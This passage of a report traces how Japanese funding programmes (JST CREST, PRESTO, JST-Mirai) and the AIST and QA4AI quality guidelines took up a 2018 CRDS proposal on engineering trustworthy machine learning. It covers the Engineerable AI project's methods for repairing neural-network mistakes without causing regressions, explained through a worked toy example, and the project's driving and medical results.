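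Takamaeda's team defined a trusted system as one that protects privacy as intended, benefits its users fairly, adapts to changing conditions and uses little energy, though few people would count low energy use as part of trust. Takeuchi's team used statistical significance as its measure of trust. Seiji Yamada's team focused on the person using the AI. It tries to detect when a doctor reading a chest X-ray relies on the AI too much or too little, and then gives the doctor a cue to reconsider.

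In November 2023, three years into the programme, the advisers told Aizawa that some teams had not explained what they took "trusted AI" to mean. She responded with two rounds of group discussion in 2024. The first went badly at times because some teams talked only about the AI's performance and others about the people using it. Fukushima's model helped by separating the *trustor*, a person who decides whether to rely on something, from the *trustee*, here the AI, whose qualities can be measured. The person's decision may not match those qualities, as when someone trusts a bad system or distrusts a good one.

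Aizawa reported that teams which had aimed only at quality assurance, or reliability, were starting to make trustworthiness their main goal. This took them further from the 2018 proposal. CRDS's central question was whether the brakes would work, which doesn't depend on whether passengers trust them. Trust is also worth studying, since people who trust a system too much may stop checking it, but shifting the emphasis to trust does not produce the tests that CRDS said were missing. Aizawa noted, however, that trust in systems that serve as social infrastructure sometimes depends mainly on performance, so trust and performance cannot be treated separately.

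ChatGPT's release in late 2022 disrupted the plans further. Aizawa acknowledged that nobody had expected such rapid progress when the area began, and she asked teams to review their plans each year. Inui's team began studying how large language models store knowledge and whether their internal reasoning matches the reasoning they were prompted to follow. Kashima's team began treating the language model as one of the partners in its human-AI teams. The breadth of the call was useful because teams with fixed technical targets might have found it harder to adapt.

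JST's mid-term evaluation, *CREST｢信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術｣研究領域中間評価報告書*, rated the research area "excellent" (優れている). The reviewers counted 530 international papers, 128 awards and six patent applications, and noted that almost every team had published software or data. These counts show that the teams were productive, but not that any AI system became safer. The reviewers also found that the teams did not work together enough. A few teams still seemed to assume that better AI quality would automatically produce trustworthy AI, yet the reviewers also thought the area should get more advice from experts in quality assurance. Perhaps their most useful request was that researchers who announce a "trusted" technology should state what they mean by trust, the conditions it depends on and the limits of any guarantee.

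MEXT has continued to address the human side of trusted AI. One of its six objectives for fiscal 2025, which JST (2025) announced in March 2025, is a safe and comfortable society in which people and AI live and work together.

### PRESTO's individual researchers

The PRESTO area, led by Hiroki Arimura of Hokkaido University, was meant for researchers who would define problems in a new way rather than extend existing AI. One of its five themes was methods for designing, developing and operating AI systems, which is nearly the same as AI software engineering. Arimura chose eleven researchers in 2020, the first year, and JST called for more applicants in 2021 and 2022.

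Masaaki Nishino of the telecoms company NTT worked on the idea that comes closest to CRDS's second challenge. He attached a separate component, called a verifier, to a learned model. The verifier checks each output against a written specification and rejects any that violate it. This could stop a text generator from contradicting a database, or an automated vehicle from choosing a dangerous action. An obvious worry is that interfering with the model will make it less accurate.

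Nishino proved that adding the verifier does not raise the theoretical upper limit on the model's error on new data, whatever the specification. He also showed that if the original model is accurate enough, engineers can add the verifier after training without losing performance. This makes sense when the specification is right, because the verifier then rejects only wrong answers. But someone has to write the specification, which is hard for inputs like road photographs.

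Satoshi Hara of Osaka University studied how users could understand a model and then correct it. One way to explain a model's decision is to show the user training examples that the model treats as similar. Hara compared methods for choosing these examples and found that a good way is to compare the directions in which two examples would move the model's parameters during training. He also developed a method that makes decision trees more stable under retraining. This is directly relevant to the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" problem, but only for decision trees, which are far easier to handle than deep networks.

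Taisuke Kobayashi of the National Institute of Informatics worked on robots that learn by trial and error. His controller avoids sequences of actions that would break a safety constraint, and it runs fast enough on an ordinary processor for a robot to interact smoothly with a person. Arimura praised the work but noted that it solved individual tasks, and hoped Kobayashi would generalise it.

Other projects had less to do with the proposal. Ayumi Igarashi of the University of Tokyo proved results about dividing indivisible goods fairly and helped make an app for sharing housework. The app's website had more than 10,000 visits by July 2022. Keisuke Fujii of Nagoya University modelled the movements of animals and sports teams, and Kazuyoshi Yoshii of Kyoto University turned recordings into sheet music.

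JST's final evaluation of these eleven projects, from a meeting in December 2023, was very favourable, and Arimura concluded that the group had produced many results likely to have a large influence on future innovation. But the only evaluators were Arimura and his fifteen advisers, who had guided the researchers throughout. The papers' acceptance by leading conferences is better evidence of their quality. Nishino's verifier and Hara's stable trees are the sort of theory CRDS had asked for, though Arimura still wanted to see the verifier tested in real applications.

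## How were its engineering ideas carried out in JST-Mirai and in quality guidelines?

JST-Mirai takes research up to the point where a company can judge whether it is usable. It funded Engineerable AI (eAI), a project much closer to the 2018 proposal than the work of most CREST teams. eAI, led by Fuyuki Ishikawa of the National Institute of Informatics, developed ways to correct particular mistakes in a trained neural network without causing new ones. However, JST had chosen the theme that led to eAI before CRDS published the proposal.

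### The call came first

Akira Maeda, who ran JST-Mirai's "super smart society" area, discussed his plans for the next year's call at CRDS's workshop in December 2017. CRDS had invited this discussion, and Toshikazu Fukushima told the participants that JST-Mirai looked like a good program for the work. Maeda wanted proposals that used existing models and knowledge as well as big data. He asked for comments and promised to review the discussion before settling the theme.

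Hiroshi Maruyama thought the strongest candidate for a national project was research that would help Japan set a world standard for evaluating the quality of machine learning. Maeda replied that this might be a subject for the economy ministry. Almost all of his applicants in 2017 had been academics, and he doubted that many would volunteer to work on standards or systems engineering.

The new theme was "Modeling and AI that Connects the Cyber and Physical Worlds". JST discussed it on 25 May at its *Open Workshop "Modelling and AI for Integration of Cyber and Physical World"* (2018). JST took applications from 12 June to 31 July and planned to start the projects after mid-November, according to its application guideline (JST, 2018). CRDS published its proposal in December, so the published document cannot have shaped the theme or the call.

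The workshop and CRDS's interviews might have influenced JST's theme, because Maeda heard the discussion and some of CRDS's drafting team came from JST's side of the programme. But JST gave other reasons in *H30年度にむけて検討中の新規公募テーマ案*, an undated draft of the theme. JST wanted to control complex physical systems such as power and transport in real time, and thought that AI researchers and simulation researchers were not working together enough. Maeda had also consulted widely, and for the area's general approach JST had analysed about 400 themes suggested by the public and interviewed 39 experts.

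The call listed four kinds of technology that JST would welcome. One concerned reliability, but none was software testing or quality assurance. In its slides for a briefing that June, *平成30年度 未来社会創造事業 「超スマート社会」 領域 募集説明会* (2018), JST also told applicants that it ruled out proposals to improve AI alone.

Nobukazu Yoshioka of the National Institute of Informatics won funding for a project to establish "machine-learning systems engineering". JST described it as combining the deductive methods of software engineering with the inductive methods of machine learning. CRDS had described the discipline it proposed in almost the same way. But CRDS had learned much of what it knew from researchers in this field, so the influence could have run in either direction.

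### Three teams become one

JST-Mirai starts many small projects and lets the promising ones grow. Under the 2018 call, JST offered 8 to 23 million yen in direct costs for an exploratory study of about a year and a half. A project that passed the stage gate at the end could receive up to about 300 million yen a year, according to the JST briefing. That was as much as a CREST team could request for its whole term. JST's evaluations of Engineerable AI do not include the amount it received, but the maximum cannot have been typical, since JST had only 5.5 billion yen for the entire programme in fiscal 2018.

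CRDS had recommended stage gates, but JST-Mirai had worked this way since it began in 2017. CRDS had also wanted the gates to choose between rival solutions to one problem, whereas JST used the first gate to merge three exploratory studies on different problems. As JST's *Engineerable AI Techniques for Practical Applications of High-Quality Machine Learning-based Systems*, the project's web page, explains, they were:

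- Yoshioka's study of reliable systems that contain machine learning;
- Kenji Suzuki's study of a deep-learning model that handles both images and symbolic data;
- Toshimitsu Ushio's study of formal methods, which use mathematical logic to specify and check a system's behaviour, for supervising data-driven control.

Ishikawa replaced Yoshioka as leader for the full project. The merger was meant to address three obstacles the researchers had identified after interviewing companies: too little data, not knowing where a model performs badly, and no good way to repair it. JST was impressed by their finding that a model that performed well on a whole data set could do extremely badly under some conditions. The combined team would test its methods on automated driving, which CRDS had wanted to put first, and on medical diagnosis.

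The full project ran from January 2021 to March 2025. According to its final report to JST, it had eight groups by the end, which included software engineers, deep-learning researchers and radiologists at two hospitals. CRDS had asked for this kind of mixture. Ushio did not lead any of the groups, and their listed research topics did not include formal methods, so that part of the original plan seems to have received less attention.

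JST approved the full project well after December 2018, so the proposal could have influenced the decision. CRDS had interviewed Ishikawa for the proposal. But Ishikawa attributed the project to growing demand for quality and software engineering in AI systems, and JST's evaluations do not mention the proposal.

### Higher accuracy, more danger

Engineers usually correct a neural network by adding examples of its mistakes to the training data and training it again. This changes millions of parameters, the numbers that determine the network's output. Each parameter affects the recognition of many objects, so retraining may fix one mistake and create another. Software engineers call it a "regression" when something that used to work stops working.

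Average accuracy can hide a regression. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 road images and makes 55 mistakes, labelling 50 cars as trucks and 5 pedestrians as roadside objects. After retraining, it mislabels only 20 cars but 15 pedestrians in the same ways. Its accuracy has risen from 94.5% to 96.5%, but it misses three times as many pedestrians. If the engineers count a missed pedestrian as ten times as serious as a car mistaken for a truck, their risk score rises from 100 to 170.

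This is why Ishikawa (2023) argued in his slides on the project, *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術*, that a target such as "85% correct" cannot make a system safe. He also contrasted his aim with explainable AI, which might show which part of a scan led a network to diagnose cancer. Ishikawa wanted engineers to be able to do something about a wrong diagnosis.

### Repairing a network

In debugging, "fault localization" narrows a failure down to the lines of code most likely to have caused it. In the project, Ishikawa's group applied the same idea to a model's parameters. Its method, DistRep, takes one type of mistake at a time, such as pedestrians classified as motorcyclists, and finds the parameters that contribute to it. It then searches for changes to those parameters that correct the mistake. Finally, it merges the repairs, giving more weight to those that fix more dangerous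 mistakes.

In a toy example, a network reduces each picture to two numbers, one for how upright the person is and one for how much of a wheel is visible. The "pedestrian" score is the upright number. The "motorcyclist" score is half the upright number plus 0.8 times the wheel number. The network chooses the label with the higher score.

A pedestrian beside a parked bicycle has an upright number of 1.0 and a wheel number of 0.8. The pedestrian score is 1.0 and the motorcyclist score is 0.5 + 0.64 = 1.14, so the network wrongly chooses motorcyclist. The wheel contributes most of the motorcyclist score, so its 0.8 multiplier is the obvious place to look for the fault.

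**Search.** Cutting the multiplier to 0.2 reduces the motorcyclist score to 0.66 and corrects the mistake.

**The repair also needs a check for regressions.** A real motorcyclist has an upright number of 0.6 and a wheel number of 1.0. The original network correctly classified this rider, with a motorcyclist score of 1.1. With the multiplier at 0.2, that score falls to 0.5, below the pedestrian score of 0.6, so the repaired network mistakes the rider for a pedestrian. With a multiplier of 0.5, the network classifies both pictures correctly. The pedestrian's picture scores 1.0 for pedestrian and 0.9 for motorcyclist, and the motorcyclist's picture scores 0.8 for motorcyclist and 0.6 for pedestrian.

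A motorcyclist whose bike is half hidden might have an upright number of 0.6 and a wheel number of 0.4. The original network narrowly classified this rider correctly, by 0.62 to 0.6. The rider will stay correctly classified only if the multiplier is above 0.75, but correcting the error on the pedestrian by the bicycle requires a multiplier below 0.625. No value works for both, so the engineer has to decide which mistake is worse. DistRep's risk weights make that decision explicit.

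Real networks have millions of parameters without such neat meanings, so the project developed other tools. NeuRecover, which Ishikawa's group made with Fujitsu, uses records of how parameters changed and which mistakes improved to protect performance on important objects. Kyushu University's ArchRepair changes the network's structure as well as its parameters, so it can make repairs that adjusting the existing parameters cannot. In the toy example, a larger network might also detect whether the person is sitting on the bike.

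The Kyushu researchers had also published DeepRepair in 2021, a method for fixing failures that engineers cannot easily describe, such as those caused by an unfamiliar kind of image noise. It copies the visual style of the failed images onto the training images and trains the network on these altered images.

These methods reduce the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" problem but do not eliminate it. Engineers can check for regressions only on the images they have. They can also repair only the types of mistakes they already know about, so the methods help little with the rare and unforeseen situations that CRDS worried about most.

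### Results on the road and in the clinic

A working group that included staff from car companies drew up a prototype safety benchmark for the project. It identified 12 types of misclassification, sorted them into three levels of risk and combined them into an overall risk score. In March 2023 the National Institute of Informatics, Kyushu University and JST announced that the repair method could fix several types of mistake together, which had been difficult before. Ishikawa later said that it lowered total risk even where existing methods struggled to make the intended repair. The announcement did not give the size of the reduction.

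By 2025 the project was using 16 measures of different misclassifications in driving scenes. According to the final report, the researchers improved at least half of them while meeting the necessary constraints. Separate measures are more informative than a single accuracy figure because a manufacturer can see which dangerous mistakes have become rarer.

The benchmark tests how a network classifies images, so its results do not show that a car would crash less often. The consequences of a mistake also depend on what the rest of the car does with the output. Ishikawa acknowledged this and described the project as a complement to Ichiro Hasuo's work on the safety of planning and control, the source of the "safety envelope" example in CRDS's proposal. Engineerable AI worked on the obstacle detection that such an envelope relies on. Ishikawa said he wanted to combine both kinds of method to argue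 that the whole car was safe, but the final report gives results only for the recognition part.

In autumn 2022, Fujitsu tried NeuRecover outside the field of driving, in an experiment on AI for public security. The March 2023 announcement said that it had limited the loss of performance, but again gave no figures.

The medical work began from the opposite problem, that there may be too few examples to train a network. Ishikawa said that training usually requires 100,000 examples or more, which is more than can be collected for a rare cancer. Suzuki's group used a massive-training artificial neural network (MTANN), which learns something like how closely an image resembles a model picture of the disease, rather than learning to label a case as diseased or healthy. Ishikawa said that about 100 training cases were enough for reliable diagnosis, and that building in knowledge of a lesion's typical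 shape made it more reliable.

The National Cancer Center and Keio University collected and prepared the medical data. The new system missed at least 50% fewer rare, atypical lesions in two major cancers than conventional AI did. This is probably the project's most impressive number, but it is hard to interpret because the final report does not give the number of lesions in the test. The reduction could be from 100 misses to 50 or from 4 to 2. The report also does not give the rate of false alarms, and a detector can miss fewer lesions by flagging more images. The project had also aimed to reduce the number of lesions that non-specialist doctors miss. JST's evaluators noted that doctors had taken part in image-reading tests, but the 50% figure compares the system only with other AI.

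A third group, under Hironori Washizaki at Waseda University, worked on linking repairs to a product's requirements, since an engineer who can repair any mistake still needs a reason to choose one over another. Its framework guides developers through analyzing needs and risks, building and repairing the model, and monitoring it in use. This is closer to CRDS's idea of a discipline than a new algorithm would be.

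### An A, with homework

The project passed its second stage gate with a grade of A, meaning the evaluators had no major concerns. In JST's report on the review, *探索加速型 第 2 次ステージゲート評価結果について*, they asked the team to keep a wider range of uses in mind.

In the final evaluation, JST again gave the project an A, for "excellent", and judged that it had achieved proof of concept in both fields. The evaluators praised its papers and awards, and noted that start-ups based on the medical and driving work were planned or already under way. They said the researchers still needed to seek approval quickly for the medical system in Japan and abroad, apply and evaluate the techniques in real workplaces, and turn them into practical tools for others to use.

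JST-Mirai required only a proof of concept. The JST guideline stated that a project did not have to be in use when it finished, but had to reach a stage where a business could judge whether it was practical. The grade is therefore good evidence that the team did what it had promised, but it does not show that carmakers or hospitals have adopted its methods.

### Standards paid for by someone else

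Maeda was right that standards would mostly fall to the economy ministry. AIST, a large public research institute, had reportedly begun considering quality standards for machine learning by the December 2017 workshop. Its funding came from the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), an agency under that ministry, not from JST.

At the workshop, Shin Nakajima had suggested grading systems that use machine learning by the level of assurance they need. Computer security already had a scale of seven levels, and car electronics a scale of four. AIST's *Quality assurance for AI/CPS software* described a similar plan. AIST would divide industry's requirements into categories or levels, with help from a committee of people from companies. It would then adapt existing engineering methods as a short-term solution, even if this somewhat reduced the AI's performance, while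 research continued on systems that were both safe and capable. Nakajima's institute was a partner in the work, so a connection is plausible, but graded levels were also a standard idea in safety engineering.

The result was AIST's Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, which sets out the kinds of quality that developers should consider and divides them into levels. The QA4AI consortium produced a separate guideline with more practical advice for engineers, such as how to plan tests. A company building a pedestrian detector might use AIST's guideline to decide how reliable the detector must be, and QA4AI's to decide how to test it.

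The March 2023 announcement cited both guidelines, along with two international safety standards, as examples of the approach behind Engineerable AI. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise in automated functions even when no part has broken, and under ANSI/UL 4600, developers provide a structured argument that their product is safe. Engineers who follow this approach must consider how each kind of mistake could cause harm, then reduce the risks that are too high. The repair methods are useful for reducing those risks because retraining, the usual remedy, is unpredictable.

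NEDO later paid AIST for a broader project on AI safety, which was scheduled to run from 23 April 2025 to 31 March 2026 under Yutaka Oiwa. AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"* lists three tasks: methods for evaluating and managing the safety of data, models and whole systems; evaluation of AI products and services for daily life; and guidelines and international standards. AIST shared the work on guidelines and standards with the company Citadel AI and commissioned four universities to research the other two tasks. The project combined standards and research much as CRDS had recommended in 2018, although again outside JST.

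### Language models and end-to-end driving

QA4AI has extended its guidance to generative AI. Ishikawa has given talks on QA4AI's generative AI quality guideline and on using language models to help test software. Both are in the list of his talks beside Ishikawa (2025), in *eAI (Engineerable AI) プロジェクトの全体像 / Overview of eAI Project*. These topics are different from repairing a language model, and the results in the eAI project's final report are about images.

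The repair methods would probably be difficult to extend to language models. DistRep begins with a list of possible mistakes, each with a risk level, and a set of images with known correct answers. A language model can give many acceptable answers to one question and an almost unlimited variety of bad ones, so engineers would have trouble even writing the list.

End-to-end driving poses a related problem, because a single network goes from camera images to driving decisions and may never produce a separate label such as "pedestrian" for an engineer to correct. The project had shown a way to repair the recognition part of an automated car, but a manufacturer that adopts an end-to-end design would first have to find new ways to define and locate the mistakes. Ishikawa returned to driving in September 2025 with his talk *自動運転におけるデータ駆動型AIに対する安全性の考え方 / Safety Engineering for Data-Driven AI in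 Autonomous Driving Systems*, given at a CRDS symposium on automated driving and trust.
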